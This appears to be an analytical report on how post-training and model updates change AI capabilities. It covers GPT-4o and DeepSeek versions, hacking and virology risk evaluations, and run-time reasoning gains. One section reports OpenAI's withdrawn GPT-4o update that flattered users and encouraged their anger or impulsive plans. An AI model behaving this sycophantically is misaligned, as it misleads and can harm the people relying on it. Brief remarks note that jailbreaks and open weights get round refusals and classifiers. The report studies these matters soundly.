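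Epoch AI's tests show almost no change between the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o. According to *GPT-4o (Nov 2024)*, the November version scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond and the May version 49. On the hardest level of MATH, the November version scored 50 per cent, against 53 for the August version in *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the three versions scored 128, 127 and 129 in order of release.

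If the November update had removed ability in science or mathematics, all three testers should have seen it. The loss probably depends on how the tester prompts the model and reads its answers, as it did with GPT-4. But two independent groups measured a decline, so a customer whose prompts resembled theirs would have gotten worse results after the update.

OpenAI comes close to saying that these versions share a base. It wrote in 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each involving new post-training. But it was describing ChatGPT, and did not say whether any of the dated versions it sold to developers had received more pretraining.

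### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

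OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings may favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the update's sycophancy. The update did well on automatic tests of mathematics, coding and general helpfulness, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A benchmark comparison of the two versions would therefore have missed the change that mattered most to users. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance.

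### DeepSeek's updates, from V3 to V3.1

DeepSeek's chain of updates is the best documented, because the company publishes scores and weights for each version. The upper half of the table follows the instruct line and the lower half follows the reasoning line. V3.1 appears in both halves, once for each of its modes.

| Version | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
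| V3 (December 2024) | 75.9 | 59.1 | 39.6 | not given |
| V3-0324 (March 2025) | 81.2 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
| V3.1, thinking off | 83.7 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 49.8 |
| R1 (January 2025) | 84.0 | 71.5 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | 85.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 87.5 |
| V3.1, thinking on | 84.8 | 80.1 | 93.1 | 88.4 |

The March update to V3 closed much of the gap with R1. R1's lead fell from 12 points to three on GPQA and from 40 points to 20 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek says it matched the updated V3's Chinese writing to R1's style, which suggests that it trained the model partly on R1's answers. The May update to R1 then widened its GPQA lead to 13 points. The gap between two models built on the same base therefore depends on which versions are compared.

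DeepSeek attributes R1-0528's improvement to deeper thinking. The new version used about 23,000 tokens per AIME question, up from about 12,000, so run-time compute per question nearly doubled while the score rose by 17.5 points. VentureBeat reported that DeepSeek also used more compute and better algorithms in post-training. V3.1 then scored about the same as R1-0528 and, according to DeepSeek, responded faster, so response length alone can't explain the later models' performance.

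*AI as Normal Technology* argued that a model's capabilities should stay largely the same between updates. That fits GPT-4 in 2023 better than DeepSeek in 2025. DeepSeek's gains of nine or ten points on GPQA in both lines are too large and too consistent to come from a change in which answers the model favours when guessing, or from a stray formatting mark.

The score on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, fell from 30.1 in R1 to 27.8 in the May version, while the GPQA score rose, according to DeepSeek's results as reproduced in Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*. Programming improved at about the same rate as GPQA, from 63.5 to 73.3 on LiveCodeBench.

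V3.1 improved most at working as an agent. Terminal-bench, in the table below, has a model complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. DeepSeek ran the two SWE-bench tests on every version with the same internal software, so these figures are easier to compare than its earlier SWE-bench results.

| Test | V3-0324 | R1-0528 | V3.1, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 45.4 | 44.6 | 66.0 |
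| SWE-bench Multilingual | 29.3 | 30.5 | 54.5 |
| Terminal-bench | 13.3 | 5.7 | 31.3 |

R1-0528 was far better than V3-0324 at mathematics but no better at repairing software, and it scored less than half as high on terminal tasks. With thinking turned off, V3.1 then scored 18 to 25 points higher than V3-0324 on all three agent tests but solved about half a problem fewer on AIME 2025. DeepSeek attributes the agent gains to post-training.

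However, V3.1's base also had extra pretraining on long documents. Agents work through long records of commands and files, so this training could have helped them too. DeepSeek says it started the extra pretraining from the original V3 checkpoint, which suggests that V3-0324 and R1-0528 were also built on that checkpoint. If so, the amount of pretraining behind the six rows of the version table differs by only about 6 per cent.

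The next update, V3.1-Terminus, had a narrower aim. DeepSeek wanted to keep the model's abilities, reduce stray characters and the mixing of Chinese and English, and further improve its coding and search agents.

### When the name stays and the model changes

People who used these models through DeepSeek's paid service sent requests to *deepseek-chat* or *deepseek-reasoner*, and DeepSeek chose which version each name referred to. It moved *deepseek-chat* to V3-0324 in March 2025 and *deepseek-reasoner* to R1-0528 in May. By June, a program written for R1 in January would have been calling a model that produced nearly twice as much reasoning on hard problems. DeepSeek's change log warned that the new version would use more tokens.

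DeepSeek still used both names after it put a preview of its V4 models on the service in 2026. It pointed them at V4 Flash, one with thinking off and the other with thinking on. Releasebot's *Deepseek Release Notes* gives 24 July 2026 as the date they would stop working. The new names, *deepseek-v4-pro* and *deepseek-v4-flash*, include the generation, but by November 2026 DeepSeek's *Change Log* was describing features of a model called *deepseek-flash*, a name that could again cover several versions.

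Customers of other companies had complained about this practice since 2023. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting weaker, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important problem, because nobody can build dependable software on a model that changes without documentation.

### What a test result is worth after an update

A published score describes one dated version under one set of prompts and run-time settings, and how well it predicts the next version's score depends on the test. Scores for recalling obscure facts hardly changed in the GPT-4o and R1 updates. Scores can change by tens of points in a few months on tests that require a fixed layout or on which the model does well only if it writes out its working. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that GPT-4 had kept its abilities after its update but that users needed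 slightly different prompts to bring them out. Repeating an old test with the old prompt can therefore underestimate the new version's abilities.

A model's average accuracy can stay fairly steady while many of its answers change. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by less than five points between March and June 2023, but Chen and colleagues found that 12 per cent of its answers were different, because the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others. Some of that could be chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice. To check this, the team compared GPT-3.5's answers to the opinion survey, and found that they differed on 3 to 7 per cent of questions between two runs of the same version and on 27 per cent between the March and June versions.

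The safest approach is to test the old and new versions side by side, but closed models can usually be compared this way for just a short time. In 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots available for only a few months. DeepSeek gave developers a separate API address for comparing V3.1-Terminus with its successor, and the address given in *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* includes an expiry date of 15 October 2025. But anyone can still download the weights of DeepSeek's older versions and run them.

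If nobody tests a model version while it is available, its scores stay missing. When Epoch AI measured progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it could not obtain scores for the original March 2023 release of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest MATH problems or a mock AIME. It used the June 2023 update for the first two and an April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo model for the third, and called the resulting gains a loose lower bound.

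## Do tests of dangerous capabilities move as much as academic benchmarks?

Lawmakers use training compute as a trigger for regulation because they expect it to track dangerous abilities. If post-training raised only AIME and Codeforces scores, compute totals could still be a fair guide to risk. Most of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the reasoning models that followed it. Scores on hacking and virology troubleshooting rose a great deal. Scores on multiple-choice tests of specialist laboratory know-how barely moved, and the models stayed well below scientists at repairing faulty laboratory procedures.

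### Is GPT-4o really o1's sibling?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full o1 that December. Outsiders widely infer that both share GPT-4o's base, and this is also the AI Futures Project's best guess. In its *o3-mini System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI credits the gains of its "o-series" to reasoning and to compute used at run time. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* describes the deep research product as an early version of o3 optimised for web browsing. Neither statement names a base, so the comparisons below are probably between models with the same base.

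### Hacking challenges

OpenAI tests hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string. The table gives the percentage of challenges each model solved in at least one of ten or twelve attempts. GPT-4.5 is a useful contrast because it was OpenAI's largest model at the time but not a reasoning model.

| Model | High-school level | Collegiate | Professional |
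|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 53 | 16 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 61 | 21 | 21 |
| Early o3, without browsing | 82 | 55 | 47 |

OpenAI puts the early o3 at nearly three times o1's score on collegiate challenges, which implies that o1 solved about a fifth of them.

The test conditions changed between models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. The later models had twelve attempts, and o3-mini had up to 60 rounds. OpenAI also repaired some broken challenges and warns that the older scores may be too low. But more attempts and longer runs are unlikely to explain a rise from 1 to 47 per cent.

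With browsing, the early o3 solved 70 per cent of the professional challenges, but it had often found solutions to them online. Once OpenAI removed those attempts, browsing made no significant difference.

The US and British governments' AI safety institutes ran a more even comparison before o1's release. The American institute gave several models the same tools and the same 40 challenges from professional competitions, with ten attempts at each (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

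| Model | Solved at least once in ten attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 27.5 | 21.0 |
| o1-preview | 35.0 | 25.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 35.0 | 29.8 |
| o1 | 45.0 | 34.5 |

GPT-4o solved 11 of the 40 challenges and o1 solved 18. With so few challenges, the margins of error are seven or eight percentage points, but every model faced the same ones. o1 solved everything that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It was also more reliable than GPT-4o, which solved two of its 11 in only 20 and 40 per cent of its attempts, while o1 solved both every time. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that took the first human team more than 75 minutes.

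The British institute used 47 other challenges, 32 of them private, and graded them by the experience a person would need to solve them. At the level of a technically skilled person with little knowledge of security, o1 solved 79 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an instruct model, solved 90. At the level of someone with one to three years in the profession, Sonnet solved 46 per cent, and US AISI and UK AISI give o1's score as 46 per cent in one place and 36 in another. o1 beat the best instruct model from another company on the American institute's challenges but not on these. The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools, so the finished model may have been better.

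### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI assesses chemical and biological threats together, but nearly all the scores it publishes are for biology. It ran chemistry question sets on o3-mini but left the results out of the system card.

The virology test in the table below has 350 multiple-choice questions, some with images, about experiments that have gone wrong. The tacit-knowledge test covers things that people usually learn only by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. In the protocol test, the model reads a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added and has to explain in its own words how to fix it. WMDP is a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The scores are from OpenAI's system cards, including the *GPT-4.5 System Card*. The GPT-4o virology score is calculated from the lead that OpenAI reports for later models.

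| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | Early o3, with browsing | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 41 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 40 (average) |
| Tacit knowledge | 69 | 72 | 63 to 68 | 72 | 63 (80th percentile of PhD experts), 80 (experts' consensus) |
| Repairing protocols | not given | 18 | 24 | 28 | 42 (median expert), 54 (experts' consensus) |
| WMDP, biology | not given | 85 | 86 | 90 | not given |

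The virology score rose by 18 points from GPT-4o to o1, more than R1's 12-point lead over V3 on GPQA, but the tacit-knowledge score did not rise. GPT-4o's score of 69 may slightly overstate its ability, because OpenAI took the most common of ten answers. On the protocol test, the best model scored only two thirds as high as the median expert.

The early o3 that scored 62 in virology was a research version without the final safety training. The version OpenAI released scored 55, below o1, so differences of a few points between these models mean little.

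Outside organisations have also tested models' virology skills. SecureBio, which supplied OpenAI's virology questions, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety and 57 virologists. The test has 322 questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*. o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts on the questions each expert had answered.

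GPT-4o had already matched the median expert, according to the published talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. If the median expert was close to the average, o3 roughly doubled GPT-4o's score. But OpenAI may have built the April 2025 release of o3 on GPT-4.1, so a newer base could account for some of the gain. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) also found that o3 scored about twice as high as the experts on the questions without images.

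The American institute tested o1 on LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions with a baseline from PhD-level scientists. o1 did about as well as the scientists at reading tables and worse in the other four categories. In one of those four, planning molecular cloning, which has only 33 questions, o1 matched the scientists when the institute gave it a Python interpreter and took its most common answer from 20 attempts. Python also improved every tested model on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so scores on those questions depended on tools as well as training. When the institute made some of the multiple-choice questions open-ended, scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had benefited from being able to eliminate options.

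### From Low to Medium

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for severe risks, had four levels at the time, called Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or below. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviewed the test results and judged the risk level.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and borderline Medium for persuasion. It then rated the o-series Medium for CBRN threats. In biology, Medium meant a model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, while High would have meant giving novices meaningful help to create one. If outsiders are right that the o-series shares GPT-4o's pretrained base, OpenAI's assessment of CBRN risk rose a level without a new pretraining run.

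More pretraining could raise the level too. OpenAI also rated GPT-4.5 Medium for these threats, although the model scored below o1 on most of the risk tests. It rated GPT-4.5 Low for cybersecurity, where the first model to reach Medium was the early version of o3 behind deep research. In its report on deep research, OpenAI also wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

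In August 2025 OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, as High in biology and chemistry (*GPT-5 System Card*). It is unclear whether that model shares a base with gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model, so the case can't show that post-training alone took a model to High. Deliberate misuse of post-training also has limits. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that after worst-case fine-tuning for biology and hacking, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss still scored below o3, which is itself below High.

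### One model with two levels of safeguards

Post-training can also reduce a risk score to zero. OpenAI asks models long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, testing versions with and without the final safety training. GPT-4.5 passed between 0 and 59 per cent of the questions without that training, depending on the stage, but none at any stage with it, because it refused to answer. Refusals show what a user can get by asking directly, but the knowledge may still be in the weights. Jailbreaks can often get round refusals, as DeepSeek's tests of V3 and R1 showed.

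At one extreme, Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, don't differ in capability at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, explains that these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's use. Anthropic released the previous pair in the same way, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls them "the same underlying model".

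Fable and Mythos therefore have the same training compute, including post-training. A biology test run through Fable would partly measure the classifiers, while the same test run on Mythos would come closer to measuring the model. Training FLOP can't reflect this difference, and neither can any measure of what the weights can do. Such classifiers also work only while the developer controls access. DeepSeek can filter R1's answers on its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

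### Reasoning, knowledge and laboratory skill

Comparing o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with GPT-4.5, a very large model without reasoning training, helps to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of knowledge. On professional hacking challenges, o3-mini solved 21 per cent and GPT-4.5 solved 2 per cent. In biology, neither model was consistently ahead. GPT-4.5 led by 56 to 53 on virology troubleshooting and by 72 to 68 on tacit knowledge, while o3-mini led by 23 to 18 on repairing protocols and by 86 to 85 on WMDP.

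Of the risk tests, hacking challenges therefore showed the clearest gains from reasoning training. They resemble the programming contests on which R1 gained most, because a program can check the answer and a model can try, inspect and correct its work step by step. Virology troubleshooting scores rose with reasoning training, and almost as much with GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run. The test seems to need both specialist knowledge and the ability to work out which facts explain a failed experiment. On WMDP, which mostly tests the knowledge alone, o1 and GPT-4.5 differ by one point.

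Reasoning training did not raise every risk score. In one of OpenAI's persuasion tests, the model has to trick GPT-4o into saying a codeword. GPT-4.5 succeeded 72 per cent of the time and the early o3 only 24 per cent, which was worse than GPT-4o. On nine machine-learning engineering tasks, US AISI and UK AISI found o1 about level with the models they compared it with, including GPT-4o.

Written tests can't show whether a model helps someone do the physical work. When OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium, it argued that novices still could not create a biological threat with the model's help, because the models could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills required. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly treats the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The American institute was unsure what o1's biology scores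 meant for real-world risk and recommended studies in which people carry out laboratory tasks with a model's help.

Hacking tests have a smaller version of the same problem. A capture-the-flag player knows the system has a weakness and usually gets a hint about where to start. OpenAI points out that real attackers have to find and combine several weaknesses while avoiding detection, and it planned to build a simulated network to test its models under those conditions.

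## How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning at run time?

A reasoning model has different weights from its instruct sibling and also writes many more tokens, so its lead reflects both training and run-time compute. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 solved 61.8 per cent with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, while GPT-4o solved 24.7 per cent with 711 output tokens. Separating the two effects matters because a developer pays for training once, but the tokens cost money every time the model answers.

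### Ord's decomposition

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's models to estimate how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning. He takes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumes, as Epoch AI did, that Anthropic trained it from the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking or with thinking budgets of various sizes, so one set of weights gives several points on a chart of score against tokens. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line, which means that multiplying the tokens by a given factor always adds about the same number of points. Ord extends this line to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used and measures how far the older model falls below it. He counts that gap as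 the training gain, because it compares the two sets of weights at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer answers:

total gain = [*f*(*t*₀) − *s*₀] + [*f*(*t*₁) − *f*(*t*₀)]

Here *s*₀ and *t*₀ are the older model's score and token count, *t*₁ is the reasoning model's token count at its longest setting, and *f* is the fitted line. The first bracket is the training gain and the second is the run-time gain.

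On MATH Level 5, the benchmark's hardest problems, the older model falls 6 points below the line. Using about 30 times as many tokens then adds 28 points, so longer reasoning at run time accounts for 28 of the 34 points, or 82 per cent. Ord repeated the calculation on GPQA Diamond and on a mock version of AIME.

| Test | Training gain | Run-time gain | Total | Share from run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
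| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

A gain of 28 points from 30 times as many tokens is about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, doubling the length of the answers would add about 6 points, as much as training on MATH did.

The mock AIME figure is the least reliable of the three. The older model scored so close to zero that a straight line can't hold there, because scores can't be negative. Ord says that an S-shaped curve would be more accurate, but that the training gain is much smaller whichever one he fits. If Anthropic also made other improvements to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his method would count them as training gain, so the gain from reasoning training would be even smaller than he estimates. However, all three results come from a single pair of models, and the share depends on how many tokens the model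 uses. If Claude had used only three times as many tokens on MATH, the same line would give a run-time gain of 9 points and a share of 60 per cent.

### Why Epoch AI found an even split

Epoch AI used the same models and concluded that training and run time contributed about equally. It converted the scores into an equivalent increase in pretraining compute rather than dividing up the points. The whole step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. Splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives a factor of about three from each source.

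Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Epoch AI attributes to training the whole gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking turned off. But even in that mode the newer model reasons in its visible answer and writes two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Ord counts the benefit of those extra tokens as a run-time gain. On his MATH line, two to three times the tokens add about 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as a training gain instead would raise training's share from 18 per cent to between 34 and 44 per cent, much of the way to Epoch AI's half. Epoch AI had warned that the extra tokens blurred its split.

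The share of the gain credited to longer reasoning also depends on whether the gain is measured in points or in log-compute. The curve that links pretraining compute to scores is S-shaped, so gaining a point near the bottom or top of the scale takes a larger increase in compute than gaining one in the middle. Suppose that training raises a score from 5 to 15 per cent and longer reasoning then raises it to 50. Training accounts for 22 per cent of the gain in points but, if the curve is logistic, 41 per cent of the gain in log-compute. If training instead raises a score from 50 to 60 and longer reasoning raises it to 95, training again accounts for 22 per cent of the gain in points but only 14 per cent of the gain in log-compute. Both units are valid, since points are useful for describing what a user sees on a test and log-compute allows a comparison with a larger pretraining run.

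### Can an instruct model use the extra tokens?

One objection to both splits is that long reasoning is useful only because of training. Ord calculates the gain from training first, then the gain from longer answers. In the reverse order, the older model would first get 30 times as many tokens without any reasoning training. If that achieved little, nearly all of the gain would be attributed to training.

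Several groups have tried something similar to this, usually by taking a majority vote among many answers. DeepSeek's AIME 2024 results include the version of Claude that Ord uses as his starting point.

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | +4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 26.7 | +10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | +13.0 |
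| Qwen 7B distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 83.3 | +27.8 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | +6.9 |

Voting multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's token use by 64, about twice the increase in Ord's MATH example, and added 11 points. Ord's total gain on the mock AIME was 49 points. The tests differ, so the figures can't be subtracted exactly, but if the effect of extra tokens is counted first, training would account for most of the gain. Voting helped the small distilled model far more, and lifted it above a single attempt by R1. Reasoning training therefore seems to make extra tokens more useful even when the model uses them on separate attempts.

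On the 2024 competition problems, voting over 16 attempts barely raised GPT-4o's score, even though the attempts used more tokens in total than R1 did. DeepSeek's explanation is that the attempts are independent, so a model that can't detect its own mistakes repeats them. Voting can only help on problems where the right answer is already the most common one.

GPT-4o and R1 have different bases, so other comparisons isolate the effect of training better. *s1* (2025) starts from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, which scores 26.7 on AIME 2024. Fine-tuning a copy on 1,000 examples of long reasoning from a Google model took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised the score to 50.0. The original model did not reach that score even with voting among as many as 64 of its answers. The researchers then made the fine-tuned model reason for longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the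 word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. This raised the score to 56.7, or two more problems, but the gains levelled off after six interventions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Even with 256 samples per question, it did not catch up with a Llama 70B model distilled from R1. They call this plateau a "reasoning floor". However, they tested only methods that don't need a separately trained model to check answers, and they accept that such a checker might narrow the gap.

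Equal token budgets close the gap on easier problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, at the same total number of tokens. It used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. This favours the model that makes many short attempts, because a real user would not know which attempt to trust. The reasoning and non-reasoning models did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025.

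The growing gap could mean that harder problems need real reasoning skill, or that the models had seen fewer of the newer questions during training. Human contestants did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests the newer exam was not harder. To avoid leaked questions, Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles whose difficulty they could set, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. At equal token budgets, the instruct models matched or beat the reasoning models on the simplest puzzles, the reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both failed on the hardest.

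### Is voting a fair substitute for long reasoning?

Voting generates tokens in parallel, while a reasoning model generates them in sequence and can build on what it has already written. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain of thought can be as effective as exponentially many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a practical example in tasks that need many steps in a row. When Google's Gemma 3 answered without thinking and voted using as many tokens as it would have used with thinking, it improved only slightly and stayed well below its results with thinking. The paper notes that voting has done much better in mathematics. An instruct model that gains little from voting might therefore still benefit from a long chain of thought.

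Attempts to get longer reasoning chains out of ordinary models, usually by showing the model its earlier answer and asking for a better one, have mostly failed too. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews this work and reports that none of it shows off-the-shelf models producing better answers this way than with parallel attempts, and that revision often doesn't help at all. Even models with reasoning training gain little from being pushed past their natural stopping point. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), two such models found the right answer to fewer problems by repeatedly revising their work than by making independent attempts with the same number of tokens.

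When Wang and colleagues compared many answers by one reasoning model to the same question, the correct ones tended to be shorter, so length alone doesn't make an answer correct. The model seems to write more when its reasoning goes wrong. Ord's line is still valid because it compares thinking budgets across a whole test, not longer and shorter answers to one question.

Running a reasoning model with few tokens tests Ord's view that the new weights add little at short lengths. Wang and colleagues cut off the reasoning of models distilled from R1 and made them answer immediately. As they cut more, scores fell to the level of models without reasoning training, which supports Ord's view. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found more benefit from the weights. An R1-distilled Qwen model prompted to skip its thinking passage still did well, especially when it could make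 many attempts in parallel. The base models did not show this pattern. The results may differ because the prompt let the model write an ordinary solution, while Wang and colleagues interrupted the model partway through.

The objection is therefore right about causes. On hard problems, longer reasoning helps little without the training, and much of the training's benefit appears only when the model reasons for longer, so no single percentage divides the credit between them. Ord accepts that training lets the model make good use of longer reasoning. His 82 per cent is best read as the share of the improvement that requires extra compute each time the model answers a question.

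### What a training-only count leaves out

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1.01 times as much to train in total as their base model, but about 30 times as much per answer when used at full strength. A training total includes the 1 per cent increase but not the thirtyfold one. It is also the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at every thinking budget, although the model's shortest and longest settings are roughly 20 points apart on MATH Level 5 on Ord's line.

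Adding run-time compute to the total would not distinguish V3 from R1. The two models had nearly the same training compute, and Shojaee and colleagues gave them equal token budgets, so their run-time compute was the same too. R1 was still ahead on AIME, because how much a token helps depends on the weights that produce it. GovAI, a research centre that studies AI policy, notes in its *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* that the European Union's AI Act and California's AI safety law both use training-compute thresholds. The report suggests that the shift to run-time compute may be undermining the assumptions behind those thresholds.

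The high cost of long reasoning limits who can use these abilities at first, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27 per cent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Part of the saving comes from distillation, so a model that used less training compute of its own can offer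 the same ability cheaply.

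## Does post-training add abilities or bring out ones the base already had?

Reasoning training gave R1 better weights than V3 as well as longer answers. It may have taught the model to do things that V3-Base could never do, or made it succeed reliably where V3-Base succeeded only occasionally.

According to the elicitation view, post-training mostly draws out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining. If so, pretraining compute still sets a limit on capability that no post-training recipe can exceed, and V3 and R1 differ in how close they come to the same limit. If post-training instead teaches new abilities, it can raise the limit, and a compute total dominated by pretraining is a poor guide to what that limit is.

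Interconnects defends the view that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base already had by comparing models to Formula 1 cars. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then gain a lot of speed by improving everything around them. *LIMA* proposed an earlier version of the idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Later training teaches it style and format, so a small set of examples should be enough for that stage. Interconnects thinks this undersells post-training, which can greatly improve results on hard problems, but agrees that most of the underlying ability comes from pretraining.

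If post-training only brings out abilities the base already has, the base should solve the same problems as its post-trained version, just less often, and a small intervention should close much of the gap. If post-training adds abilities, the post-trained model should solve problems that the base fails however often it tries. Part of a gain in test scores may be neither, because a model can learn the answer format that a test expects or recall answers it has already seen.

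### Many attempts at the same problem

The usual test of these predictions is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base solves each of them in 10 per cent of its attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base averages 10 per cent and the trained model 45. With 16 attempts, the base reaches 81 per cent and the trained model stays at 50. The base can therefore solve more problems, even though the trained model is more reliable.

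Researchers estimate pass@*k* by drawing a larger number of answers, *n*, and counting the correct ones, *c*. The chance that *k* of those answers include at least one correct one is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one of four answers is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 per cent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 hard mathematics problems from Omni-MATH and tested it at several points during the run. The scores below are for problems held out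 from training.

| Reinforcement learning steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

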